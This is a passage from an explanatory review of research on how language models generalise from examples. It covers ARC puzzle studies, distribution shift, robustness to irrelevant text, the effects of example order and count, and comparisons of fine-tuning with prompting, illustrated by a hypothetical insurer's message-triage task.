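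Some of the P-ARC scores are also hard to interpret. In the Classification test, a model that called every pair invalid would pass 16% of the time, while Gemini passed 19% of the time and MiniMax 14%. The models had the most trouble with wrong grids made by people, accepting between 47% and 71% of them. Some of these came from team members who had misread the rule, and others from the puzzle's designer. As Beger and colleagues acknowledge, a pair that breaks the intended rule may follow another rule that fits the demonstrations just as well. Accepting such a pair would not necessarily be a mistake in reasoning.

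To limit costs, the researchers mostly ran the models at low reasoning settings. The gain from higher settings is unknown, but reasoning clearly matters. With no thinking budget, Claude passed all five tests on 21.8% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with 37.6% in the main experiment.

We also don't know how ordinary people would do on the five tests, because no group of volunteers took them. The team only showed each P-ARC puzzle to two or three of its own members and kept it if at least one produced the right grid. People would surely not pass everything either, since they can get bored, miscount cells or misplace a square. Without their scores, it is hard to say whether 46.6% is far below human competence or fairly close to it.

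### Ten inputs instead of one

Researchers can also check for the intended rule by asking the same kind of question repeatedly with new inputs. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote software that generates puzzles around ConceptARC's 16 ideas and used it to make ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new puzzles with three demonstrations and ten test inputs each. They ran eight reasoning models with downloadable weights on the set three times each.

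The best was Qwen3.5-27B, which got 63.5% of the test inputs right. It solved at least one of the ten inputs in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%. Here, too, arithmetic gives a useful comparison. If the model had a 63.5% chance on every input, independently of the others, it would solve all ten in about 1% of puzzles:

0.635¹⁰ ≈ 0.011.

It would also almost never fail all ten. The model actually solved all ten far more often than that, and failed all ten in nearly 7% of puzzles. So its successes were concentrated in some puzzles, as we would expect if it had found a reliable rule for those but not for others.

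But in 70% of puzzles, the model solved some of the ten inputs and missed others. If it had always either found the intended rule and applied it perfectly or found nothing useful, it would have scored ten or zero every time. Only about 37% of its right answers came from puzzles it solved completely, so anyone who concluded from a single right answer that the model could solve the whole puzzle would usually have been wrong.

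The scores alone don't show why a model solved some puzzles only partly. It may have used an unintended rule that works on only some inputs, or it may have found the intended rule but made copying mistakes. The researchers did not ask for the rules in words, but the differences in accuracy between concepts offer a clue. Qwen3.5-27B got 83% of inputs right on puzzles about the centre of a grid, but only 40% on puzzles about order, 36% on those about "same and different" and 33% on counting. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the counting puzzles may be hard partly because the answer appears as coloured stripes laid over the original grid.

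Faulty puzzles probably don't explain much of this. A reviewer found that 6.2% of the puzzles were inconsistent or ambiguous, and the team corrected them. In a second review, 99.75% passed. However, the reviewers saw the test examples as well as the demonstrations, which may have made some rules look more obvious than they were from three demonstrations alone.

The researchers also tested the effect of more demonstrations, using VARC, a small network with about 18 million weights. They trained it from scratch on the demonstrations from all 1,600 puzzles. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it got 17.6% of the test inputs right and solved 2% of puzzles completely. With 24 per puzzle, it got 77.4% right and solved 58.3% completely, far more than Qwen3.5-27B did. Extra demonstrations can rule out wrong rules, but they also gave the network eight times as much data from which to learn how such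 grids work in general. The experiment does not separate these two benefits, and VARC, unlike Qwen3.5-27B, has no pretraining on text. The result does show that VARC was capable of solving many of the puzzles it failed with three demonstrations.

### What the models represent internally

A model that answers unevenly may still have formed a general idea of the rule. Mondorf and colleagues looked for such ideas in the models' internal states. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B's state just after the third demonstration, when it should have enough information to infer the rule. To reduce the influence of particular examples, they averaged the states over eight sets of demonstrations for each puzzle.

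The software builds each puzzle from a layout of objects, a selector that determines which objects change, and an action that determines how they change. In "remove the top and bottom objects", the selector is "top and bottom" and the action is "remove". The researchers compared the model's internal state on one puzzle with its states on two others, one with the same action and one with a different action, and checked which was more similar. If the states carried no information about the action, the puzzle with the same action would be closer 50% of the time.

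At the layer where this measure peaked, it was closer 73.4% of the time. The figure was still 71.6% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, so the grids' appearance explains little of the result. The model evidently represents operations such as recolouring, removing or moving in a similar way across quite different puzzles. This is some of the best evidence here of a stable abstraction. These representations resemble the function vectors described earlier, which also represent a task inferred from examples.

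For the selector, the figure at the same layer was only 57.7%. This may help explain answers such as Gemini's in the top-and-bottom task, where it was right to remove two objects but chose them by size instead of position. But Gemini is a different model, and selectors may be harder to detect with this measure. Mondorf and colleagues also caution that their evidence is correlational. They did not alter the internal states to see whether the answers changed, so the model may not use this information when it solves a puzzle.

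### When an unintended rule is good enough

One reply to these studies is that an unintended rule isn't necessarily wrong, because the demonstrations usually fit several rules and a model that picks any of them has solved the puzzle as it was set. Beger and colleagues accept this. They call such rules unintended rather than incorrect, and note that unhumanlike reasoning can be valuable for finding new patterns in scientific data.

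Designers can disagree about the rule as well. In one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, every demonstration is a 3-by-3 grid with one grey cell in each row, and the grey cell's position determines the row's new colour. Beger and colleagues describe two generators that other researchers wrote to produce more examples of this puzzle. One keeps to 3-by-3 grids, while the other allows wider grids and divides each row into three regions. Both fit the demonstrations. When the PotARCin team scored the models' programs on the more broadly generated versions of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, only about 3% were right. It would be unfair to call the rest failures of understanding, since the demonstrations didn't show how far to extend the rule.

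The reply is less convincing for rules that use the code numbers of the colours. ARC's designers chose those numbers arbitrarily, and a rule that depends on their order fails if someone renumbers the colours. Most people would also agree that "take the middle colour" describes the puzzle better than Claude's recipe with the least common colours. Chollet built this preference into ARC, where a simple combination of basic ideas counts as a better description than a complicated one.

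None of the three studies tested a model from the top of ARC Prize's November table, but the high scores there suggest that unintended rules account for fewer of the right answers. GPT-6.2 misses 4.2% of ARC-AGI-2. If all of those misses came from unintended rules, and such rules still gave the right answer 55% of the time, as o3's did on ConceptARC, then only about 5% of the puzzles would be answered correctly through an unintended rule. This estimate is rough, because ARC scoring commonly allows two attempts, which makes a bad rule more likely to pass, and because a model trained on many similar puzzles might learn shortcuts that rarely fail on puzzles of that type.

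An organisation wants the model to follow the intended rule, not just any reasonable reading of the examples. But an unintended rule may still serve it well. If the insurer's model marked a message urgent whenever the customer mentioned a hospital, an ambulance or severe pain, it might never miss an emergency. It would also wrongly flag refund requests for trips cancelled because of a past hospital stay, but staff could tolerate those false alarms. However, an unintended rule can stop working when circumstances change, as the phone rule did when the insurer launched its app.

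## How far does accuracy hold when inputs differ from the examples?

The insurer example was invented. To measure real losses of accuracy, researchers have to control how far the test inputs are from the demonstrations, which is easiest with artificial tasks. De Wynter (2025) did this on a large scale in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, collecting 1.89 million predictions from each of four language models.

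### A strict definition of learning

De Wynter's definition comes from a 1984 theory by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. A learner f sees examples drawn from a distribution P, which sets how likely each possible input is. It then faces a test set E drawn from another distribution, Q. The learner has learned the task if, for any Q,

Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here error(f, E) is the share of the test set that the learner gets wrong, and ε and δ are small tolerances. If ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the learner must be at least 95% accurate on at least 99% of such test sets. For in-context learning, the demonstrations are the examples from P and the new input is a draw from Q. Only experiments can show whether a given model meets the standard.

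In the usual version of Valiant's theory, the test inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. Success for every Q is a much harder standard to meet, though De Wynter treats the change as a matter of wording. For instance, no learner, human or machine, could be sure of labelling typed emergencies correctly from the insurer's six messages alone. It is more useful to ask how quickly accuracy falls as Q moves away from P.

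### Nine tasks made of symbols

De Wynter chose tasks with exact rules and wrote most of the inputs in arbitrary symbols, so that the models had to rely on the demonstrations more than on what they already knew. The table gives accuracy in percentages. "Best average" is the highest average across the models for any prompt.

| Task | Question | Best single model | Best average | Simple classifier |
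| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | Does this string of 0s and 1s have an even number of 0s? | 90 | 80 | 95 |
| Pattern matching | Does this string contain "abcabb"? | 96 | 94 | 87 |
| Reversal | Is the second part the first part backwards? | 77 | 61 | 72 |
| Stack | Do these operations turn the first string into the second? | 92 | 73 | 72 |
| Hamiltonian path | Does this path visit every point in the network exactly once? | 93 | 89 | – |
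| Maze completion | Do these moves connect two parts of a path? | 83 | 77 | – |
| Maze solution | Do these moves lead from the start to the exit? | 70 | 63 | – |
| Vending machine, check | Is this the right balance after these payments and purchases? | 94 | 81 | 84 |
| Vending machine, sum | What is the balance? | 20 | 16 | – |

De Wynter deliberately mislabelled about 5% of the inputs, so a model that had learned a rule perfectly would score about 95%.

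The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5-MoE, all from 2023 or 2024. Each received up to 100 demonstrations. Some prompts contained only demonstrations, and others added a description of the task, its formal rules, or instructions that a program had refined. With chain-of-thought prompts, the model wrote out its steps before answering. With all other prompts, it could produce only three tokens and so had to answer immediately.

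A random process generated the inputs by moving between states with fixed probabilities and producing symbols as it went. De Wynter varied those probabilities to make five test sets per task. The first set matched the demonstrations. In the other four, the largest difference between the demonstration and test distributions was 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85, respectively. Each set had 1,000 inputs, for a total of 45,000 across nine tasks, and the models answered them under many different prompts.

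The same numerical shift changed the strings differently in each task. Parity strings stayed at about 18 characters and changed only in their mix of symbols. Reversal strings grew from an average of 86 characters to 567, and pattern-matching strings from 40 to 179. A longer string can be harder even for someone who knows the rule, so a drop in accuracy on reversal or pattern matching doesn't prove that the model had learned the wrong rule.

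### What more examples improved, and what the shift cost

More demonstrations raised average accuracy in every prompt style, and most tasks reached their best average with 50 or 100, far more than the handful people often use. Prompts with only demonstrations improved most. On maze completion, their average accuracy rose from 9% with two demonstrations, the worst result of any prompt on that task, to 77% with 100, the best. Many of the failures with few demonstrations were answers in the wrong format.

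The differences between models and between prompt styles also narrowed. De Wynter replaced the task description with random words and found that, with enough demonstrations, these prompts reached 80% on parity, the same as the best normal prompt, and 92% on pattern matching, against 94%. This is consistent with the Bayesian formula, in which the description would count as one more factor. But random words fell well short on other tasks, reaching 56% on the stack task, against 73% for the best normal prompt, and 68% on Hamiltonian paths, against 89%.

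Chain-of-thought prompts lost the most accuracy when inputs differed from the examples. De Wynter measured each prompt style's loss as the slope of a line fitted across the five test sets. The slope was −1.4 for chain of thought, −0.5 for prompts with descriptions and −0.4 for demonstrations alone. If the slopes are in percentage points per step from one test set to the next, which is consistent with the spreads reported beside them, chain of thought lost about 6 points in total and the other two styles about 2 each. GPT-4o with chain of thought lost about 11 points.

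Chain of thought also gave the best results on four of the nine tasks, so it was often both the most accurate style and the most fragile. De Wynter attributes this fragility to chain of thought tying the model more closely to the demonstrations' distribution. Formatting may also contribute. The scoring counted any answer in the wrong format as an error, and when de Wynter left those answers out, chain of thought's extra sensitivity was hard to see.

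An average loss of 2 points doesn't show that the models were robust, because many of them were close to guessing. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions scores about 50% however much the inputs change. On the vending-machine sum, accuracy barely fell when the inputs changed because the models nearly always got it wrong to begin with. Accuracy fell most on reversal, where the strings grew most.

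### Similar tasks and simple classifiers

The best averages for pattern matching and maze solution were 31 points apart, although a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory can solve both. Reversal and the stack task, which both need extra memory, were 12 points apart. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning does not give a model a general method for a whole class of tasks. However, two tasks in the same formal class can be very different in practice. Pattern matching involves finding six letters in a row, while maze solution involves following moves through a maze.

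The simple classifiers were decision trees, small neural networks and a method that copies the labels of the most similar examples. On three of the five tasks where de Wynter tried them, they beat the language models' best average. But they trained on 2,000 examples, while the language models saw at most 100, and the best single language model beat them on four of the five tasks. The classifiers also lost accuracy on every task except parity when inputs differed from the examples, so these results don't show that they are a safer choice for such inputs.

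De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a real but fragile form of learning. That seems fair for older models answering questions about strings of symbols. Extending it to the insurer's messages would be risky, as de Wynter also warns, because knowledge from pretraining helps much more with ordinary language. The experiment also excluded reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but still have trouble with shifted inputs.

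Results were more encouraging on a different artificial task. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models read random walks through a network of named points and predicted which point was two steps to the right. The demonstrations used the same network layout as the question but put the names in different places, so copying an answer would not work. Demonstrations improved every model's predictions on every layout, with smaller gains as the number of demonstrations approached 32. They helped even when they came from a different network than the question.

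### Irrelevant text changes individual answers

In ordinary use, inputs often contain extra material that the examples lack, such as a whole email thread that a customer pastes above a one-line question. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested an extreme version of this by putting about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before academic and factual questions from four datasets. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The prompts contained no demonstrations, so the experiment concerns robustness to extra text in general.

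Average accuracy usually changed little. For GPT-5.5, it moved by at most 0.9 percentage points on any dataset. Some changes were larger. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on short factual questions, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 on graduate-level science.

A steady average can conceal changes that cancel out. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions with and without irrelevant text. Ten answers turn from right to wrong, and ten from wrong to right:

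| | Right with extra text | Wrong with extra text | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right without it | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong without it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% both times, but 20 of the 100 results have changed.

Zhang and colleagues measure this with the average size of the change, ignoring its direction:

instability = (1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|,

where N is the number of questions and Δᵢ is the change in the model's chance of answering question i correctly. In the table, instability is 20%. The real figures were lower, between 0.8% and 13.6%, but the changes were concentrated in a small share of questions. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell by 2.1 points and its instability was 4.6%. On the tenth of questions that suffered most, its accuracy fell by 26.2 points. GPT-5.5 lost 10 points on its worst tenth,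 and Mistral Large 3 lost 47.3.

Some of these changes would happen anyway, because a model can give different answers to the same question. The researchers therefore asked each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, and subtracted the change they would expect from chance. Largely the same questions were affected in different halves of each model's trials, but the changes on MMLU-Pro had an average correlation of zero between models. An organisation that switches models therefore can't assume that the same questions will be affected.

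Step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4.1's instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3%, and the loss on its worst tenth from 19.7 points to 6.4. This contrasts with de Wynter's results, but the two experiments changed different things. Zhang and colleagues did not change the question itself, so a model that reasons has a chance to return to it. In de Wynter's experiment, a longer string of symbols gives the model more steps to get wrong. Even at high reasoning effort, some of GPT-5.4's answers became much less accurate.

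The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 more natural kinds of irrelevant text, including web pages and earlier questions from the same dataset with the model's answers. The earlier questions and answers caused the most instability on both datasets tested. A few-shot prompt has much the same form, though its demonstrations are supposed to be relevant.

### When added examples lower accuracy

Adding demonstrations does not always help. The closest experiment to the insurer's task is in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), where models sorted patients' messages by urgency. They were scored by macro-F1, which combines false alarms and missed cases for each category, then averages across categories. The models' average score was 0.351 with no demonstrations, 0.356 with four and 0.406 with 12. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved at each step.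 A small Llama model did worse with four demonstrations than with none but best with 12, while Qwen3-8B did best with four. According to the paper, a prompt with a better overall score may still change the balance between messages marked too urgent and messages not marked urgent enough.

In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) report larger drops in performance when models sorted news articles into four topics. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, scored 0.907 with no examples, 0.635 with two and 0.785 with five. Llama 4 Scout also did best with no examples, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash Lite did slightly better with them.

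This is weak evidence about the number of examples. The test used only 200 articles from one dataset. Llama 4 Scout's score went up and down as examples were added, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered. The program that read the answers had also misread many of Llama 3.3's, and the published table marks only that model's scores as corrected.

Demonstrations helped most of the models in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026), which tested 12 open models on Ukrainian news topics and court decisions. Two models did not give usable answers. Demonstrations helped nine of the other ten on news, and the average gain across the ten was 24 points. On court decisions, they helped eight of the ten, and the average gain was 3.4 points. Llama 3.3 was the only model that did worse on both, by five of the 204 news items and two of the 196 court decisions. One other model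 did worse on court decisions, by a single case. None of these losses was statistically significant.

Ovcharov's main interest was why demonstrations might do harm. A prompt with demonstrations is five to eight times as long as one without, so the extra length could affect the model whatever the demonstrations contain. To separate the two effects, Ovcharov replaced the demonstrations with random text of the same length and measured how far the model's internal state moved:

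content effect = shift with demonstrations − shift with random text.

For Llama 3.3, random text produced a shift of 0.252, which is 79% of the full shift of 0.319. Models with a larger content effect tended to gain more from demonstrations on news, with a correlation of 0.65. This correlation is based on ten models and falls to 0.50 without one of them.

The random-text control is a good idea, but it cannot show how much a longer prompt lowers accuracy, because Ovcharov did not measure accuracy with the random text. In the abstract, Ovcharov also attributes 40% to 79% of the movement to length, but the share is below 40% for nine of the 12 models in the paper's own table. In a further test, Ovcharov stopped Llama 3.3 from using the demonstrations when it chose its answer, and accuracy rose from 55.9% to 59.3%. This is more direct evidence of harm, but the gain amounts to only seven news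 items.

The other papers report smaller losses. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) found that too many examples made some models worse at classifying software requirements, and it recommends finding the best number for each model. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro made more formatting errors on mathematics and science questions with 250 or 400 demonstrations than with a few. It also did no better on them, presumably because it had learned how to do such questions in pretraining. *FewMMBench* (2026) reports small gains and occasional losses for models that process pictures and text. These results support trying a prompt with no examples before adding any, but they give little reason to expect examples to seriously harm most models' performance.

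### Order, balance and format

The accuracy of early language models could depend heavily on how a prompt was arranged. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zhao and colleagues (2021) found that reordering the examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points, and that Lu and colleagues (2022) found orders that brought models' accuracy close to chance. Zhang and colleagues cite an even larger effect from Sclar and colleagues (2024), in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted accuracy by up to 76 points.

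Newer models are much less sensitive to the order of the demonstrations. Li and colleagues tested 15 models, from one with 0.5 billion weights to Gemma-3 with 27 billion, as well as GPT-5 nano. For each task they made ten sets of demonstrations and put each set in ten different orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged about 2.0 points between orders, compared with 2.3 between sets. If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, the best and worst of ten orders would differ by about 6 points. That is enough to change which of two prompts looks better, but much smaller than the largest gaps seen in older models. GPT-5 nano was slightly more sensitive to order than average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

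An organisation can find a good order for the examples by testing several on labelled cases. In Li and colleagues' experiments, about 250 cases were enough to find an order close to the best available. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another, so the organisation has to repeat the search for each task.

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that as demonstrations were added, accuracy varied less with their order on tasks without reasoning, but more on tasks where the demonstrations included worked reasoning.

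On de Wynter's artificial tasks, the order and label balance of the demonstrations had little effect on accuracy. When every demonstration given to GPT-4o had the same label, its average accuracy was at least as high as with a balanced set, though it varied more. Its average fell from 48% to 43% when it was given a new random set of demonstrations for each question. These averages include many prompts on which the model did little better than guessing, so they are poor evidence that a customised service can ignore label balance.

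None of these changes tests for a shortcut like the phone rule. *Large Language Models Can Be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tested for shortcuts in language tasks by planting cues in the demonstrations, such as a word that always appeared with one label. When the same cue appeared in test inputs that needed a different label, the models often followed it, and larger models were more likely to do so. De Wynter also suspects that models rely too much on accidental features of the demonstrations, but did not test this by planting any. The 2023 result may not apply to current assistants. The insurer could run a similar test on its own model by adding a harmless phrase, such as "Sent from my phone", to every urgent demonstration and then to some refund requests.

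## Does fine-tuning on the examples generalise better than prompting with them?

Most of the results on shifted inputs so far come from models given their examples in a prompt. The insurer could instead fine-tune a model on its labelled messages. Early research suggested this would be riskier, because fine-tuned models often relied on shortcuts and prompted models seemed to cope better when inputs changed.

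### Early comparisons were unequal

That research mostly compared small fine-tuned models with large prompted ones. In a separate 2023 study, Si and colleagues found that GPT-3, prompted with a few examples, was much more robust to shifted inputs than a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large model. But GPT-3 has about 500 times as many weights, and RoBERTa-large had trained on a full dataset. Size, amount of data and method all differed, so the study could not show which of them made GPT-3 more robust.

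*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared fine-tuning and prompting using the same models and number of examples. The seven models came from the open OPT family and ranged from 125 million to 30 billion weights. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For each model, the researchers drew ten random sets of 16 examples from an ordinary dataset, then tested the model on sentence pairs that share most of their words. For instance, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", but a model that answers yes whenever the words overlap will get this wrong.

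Fine-tuning did at least as well as prompting on these pairs at nearly every model size. In the model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuning led by 12 percentage points after training on one dataset and by 9 after training on another. The leads were 11 and 8 points at 13 billion weights. At 30 billion, fine-tuning was 2 points behind with one dataset and level with the other.

Mosbach and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning outperformed prompting at 30 billion weights. This conclusion seems to depend on how they chose a checkpoint from each training run. The figures above come from the checkpoints that did best on ordinary inputs. Fine-tuning looked better when they chose the checkpoints that did best on the shifted test itself, which they admit is unrealistic. They also found that 50 shifted cases were enough to tell good checkpoints from bad ones. The insurer receives about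 five typed emergencies a month, so it would have to write most of its 50 cases.

Results varied widely between sets of examples. When Mosbach and colleagues prompted the largest model with examples from one dataset, it did well on the shifted pairs in only four of ten runs. Some fine-tuned models abruptly switched from one way of answering to another partway through training. On a third dataset, about recognising paraphrases, only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models scored higher than they would have by always giving the more common answer.

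This comparison is dated because the OPT models had no instruction tuning and their context window was too small for 32 examples from one of the datasets. But it did show that prompting's advantage in the early studies came at least partly from model size.

### Drawing conclusions from new facts

An adapted model may also need to use what it has learned in ways that the examples never show. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They invented facts, mostly about nonsense words, so that the model could not know the answers from pretraining, and either fine-tuned the model on these facts or put them in its prompt.

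| Material | Amount | What the model must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons between nonsense things | 100 comparisons, each in 10 examples | Reverse the comparison |
| Pairs of nonsense statements | 69 examples | Draw the conclusion |
| Fictional celebrities | 3,600 examples | Pick the name that fits a description |
| A hierarchy of 110 renamed categories | 2,200 short documents | Reverse facts, combine them, and infer facts about sparsely described categories |

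Only the 69 pairs of statements are few-shot by the usual standard. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained a random eighth of the documents because the model did worse with very long prompts.

One of the comparisons is "femp are more dangerous than glon", which implies that "glon are less dangerous than femp". In the test, the model has to choose between the implied statement and "glon are more dangerous than femp".

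Fine-tuning makes each word of the training sentence more probable given the words before it. It raises, for example,

p("glon" | "femp are more dangerous than").

To pass the test, the model must give "less" a higher probability than "more" here:

p("less" | "glon are") > p("more" | "glon are").

The training sentence ends with "glon", so it never trains the model on what should follow "glon are". Fine-tuning may still change the probabilities of the two answers indirectly, but no training signal favours the correct answer. A prompted model can attend to the original sentence while it compares the two answers.

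The gap was largest for the fictional celebrities. Gemini was almost always right with the dataset in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning, although guessing among the four names would give 25%. In training, some names had appeared after their descriptions and others only before them. The fine-tuned model always chose names from the first group, regardless of the description. The near-zero score therefore reflects this bias as well as a failure to reverse the facts.

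Prompting had a smaller lead on the nonsense comparisons. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that long prompts full of nonsense confuse the model, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also lowered its accuracy. On the paired statements, the model should conclude, for example, that all troff are yomp when given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Fine-tuning beat guessing on these, but prompting did much better.

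In the hierarchy of categories, prompting was moderately better overall, and both methods struggled with categories that had only one stated fact. Fine-tuning alone did produce some correct reversals here. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts help. If the training text includes the facts that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the model has another way to infer that eagles are birds.

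A smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with prompting than with fine-tuning on some of these tests. The advantage of prompting therefore depends on how well the model can use a long prompt.

In a side experiment that used only a handful of examples, Lampinen and colleagues made up an operation on mathematical expressions that resembles taking a derivative. For example, it turns 64ˣ into x⁶⁴ and replaces "sin" with "meep". With four or eight examples, prompting generally produced answers closer to the correct ones than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning improved as the number of examples grew, while prompting stayed about the same. The researchers call these results preliminary, and they fine-tuned on only three sets of examples at each size.

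### Adding the conclusions to the training data

Because Gemini could draw the conclusions when the facts were in its prompt, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write out such conclusions and added them to the fine-tuning data. In one prompt, they gave the model a single sentence and asked for rephrasings and reversals. In the other, they gave it the whole training set along with one document from it, and asked for everything that followed from that document when combined with the rest.

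Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset matched prompting on the celebrity tests and beat it on the nonsense comparisons, the paired statements and many of the hierarchy tests. It also improved answers to rephrased versions of facts already in the training data. Splitting the documents into single sentences helped further. If a document states a fact twice, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the model learns less from the second.

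However, the added sentences can include the test answers. The prompt for single sentences contains examples of reversals, so a model that follows it will turn "femp are more dangerous than glon" into "glon are less dangerous than femp". Fine-tuning on the reversed sentence teaches the model that fact but doesn't necessarily teach it to reverse others.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026), supports this reading. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of facts and added written-out conclusions for only one of them. On the other set, the model did not do measurably better than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

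Chaudhry and colleagues had more success when they trained the model to reason before answering. They first fine-tuned it on sample reasoning from another model, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. The model learned to recall relevant facts and combine them, and it could also do this with facts that were not used in the reasoning training. On conclusions that combine two facts, it did almost as well as a model given all the facts in its prompt.

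Pure reversals remained difficult. To find a celebrity from a description, the model could suggest names and recall the description of each, since it had learned to go from name to description. This worked much better than guessing, but the model often made mistakes when checking the names and performed much worse than the prompted version. Reasoning therefore reduces the disadvantage of fine-tuning but does not remove it.

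For the made-up derivative, Lampinen and colleagues added a line before each answer that named the kinds of function involved. This helped more with eight examples than with four. Lines written by a language model did not bring the same improvement, though the researchers had not refined the prompt used to write them. So there is good evidence for adding conclusions to large collections of facts, but little for adding them to a handful of demonstrations.

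### Languages with exact rules

The intended rule in a natural-language dataset is hard to state exactly. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented languages defined by formal grammars. In one grammar, a unit called A10 becomes either "3 1" or "1 2 3" with equal probability, and larger units consist of smaller ones in a few permitted orders. A program can check whether any string obeys the grammar.

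The researchers gave 18 open models (0.5 to 13 billion weights) between 1 and 1,024 strings from a language. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to new valid strings and to strings with a single error. The score, AUC, is the chance that a random valid string gets a higher probability than a random invalid one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

When Ghosh and colleagues compared fine-tuning and prompting on equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning scored higher in most models, and its lead grew with more strings. Prompting came close in three models of about 7 billion weights. After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. Prompting scores varied far more, and with up to 32 strings, the averages for model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral.

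Prompting also depended more than fine-tuning did on which tokens made up the language. A Qwen model did worst with tokens that were rare in its pretraining data, even though the grammar was the same. Niu and colleagues similarly found that models continue patterns of rare tokens less accurately. An organisation whose data consists of unusual product codes might therefore have more reason to fine-tune.

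Ghosh and colleagues then changed between one and five of the grammar's rules and tested the models on the altered languages. The two methods did about equally well, and did well only when one rule had changed. This result is little evidence about shortcuts, because a string from an altered language may break the original rules, and even a model that had learned those rules perfectly need not favour such a string. For the insurer, changing the grammar is like changing the definition of URGENT, whereas a typed emergency is a new kind of input under the old definition.

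The researchers also repeated part of Mosbach and colleagues' comparison and again found that fine-tuning generalised better to the shifted sentence pairs. They doubt that this result is reliable, partly because some models may have seen the dataset in pretraining. Their own experiments are also limited because they didn't use instruction-tuned models or LoRA.

### What changes inside the model

Two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied this using a task with two inputs, both whole numbers below 100. When each pair of numbers is plotted as a point on a chart, a straight line divides the points labelled "Baz" from those labelled "Rud". The researchers varied the angle of the line and gave the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 up to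 200 examples of each label.

Accuracy was similar with both methods and rose at a similar rate, but the prompted model relied more on patterns learned in pretraining. It did especially well when the line was at 45 degrees, where the task is equivalent to deciding which number is larger. When the true line was at 30 or 60 degrees, the line that best fitted its answers was closer to 45. The fine-tuned model showed a smaller shift in the same direction.

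The order of the labels could also mislead the prompted model. When the examples strictly alternated between Baz and Rud, the model ignored the numbers and gave every input it was asked to label the next label in the sequence, even if the prompt had shown that input with the other label. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect. An organisation can avoid this problem by shuffling its examples.

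Confavreux and colleagues also compared the model's internal states for different inputs. With prompting, the states in every layer still reflected the particular numbers in the input. With fine-tuning, the states in the middle layers formed two tight groups, one per label, and lost much of the information that distinguished the inputs. LoRA reduced this effect, but its states were still more like those from full fine-tuning than those from prompting. The same contrast appeared in a Qwen model.

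Fine-tuning does not necessarily protect against shortcuts by suppressing irrelevant features, because only the labels in the training data determine which features count as irrelevant. In the insurer's six messages, arriving by phone predicts the label perfectly, so nothing in the training data would lead fine-tuning to suppress that feature. It might instead suppress details that the insurer later needs, such as the customer's language. Confavreux and colleagues predict that this loss of detail makes a fine-tuned model harder to transfer to another task, but they did not test this. They also did not alter the internal states to see whether the answers changed, so they showed only a correlation between the internal states and the answers.

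### One procedure or a hundred examples

Fine-tuning data can also contain the rule itself. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can learn to carry out a procedure from training on its text, without examples of it being applied. Their procedures were short, randomly generated Python functions that turn one whole number into another.

Training on the code alone achieved little. The model first needed to learn how code in its training data relates to behaviour, so the researchers gave it 100 functions with 30 worked examples of each, then trained it on the code of 100 new functions without examples. Qwen3-14B computed the new functions correctly 37% of the time when it was given only their names and could write out its steps.

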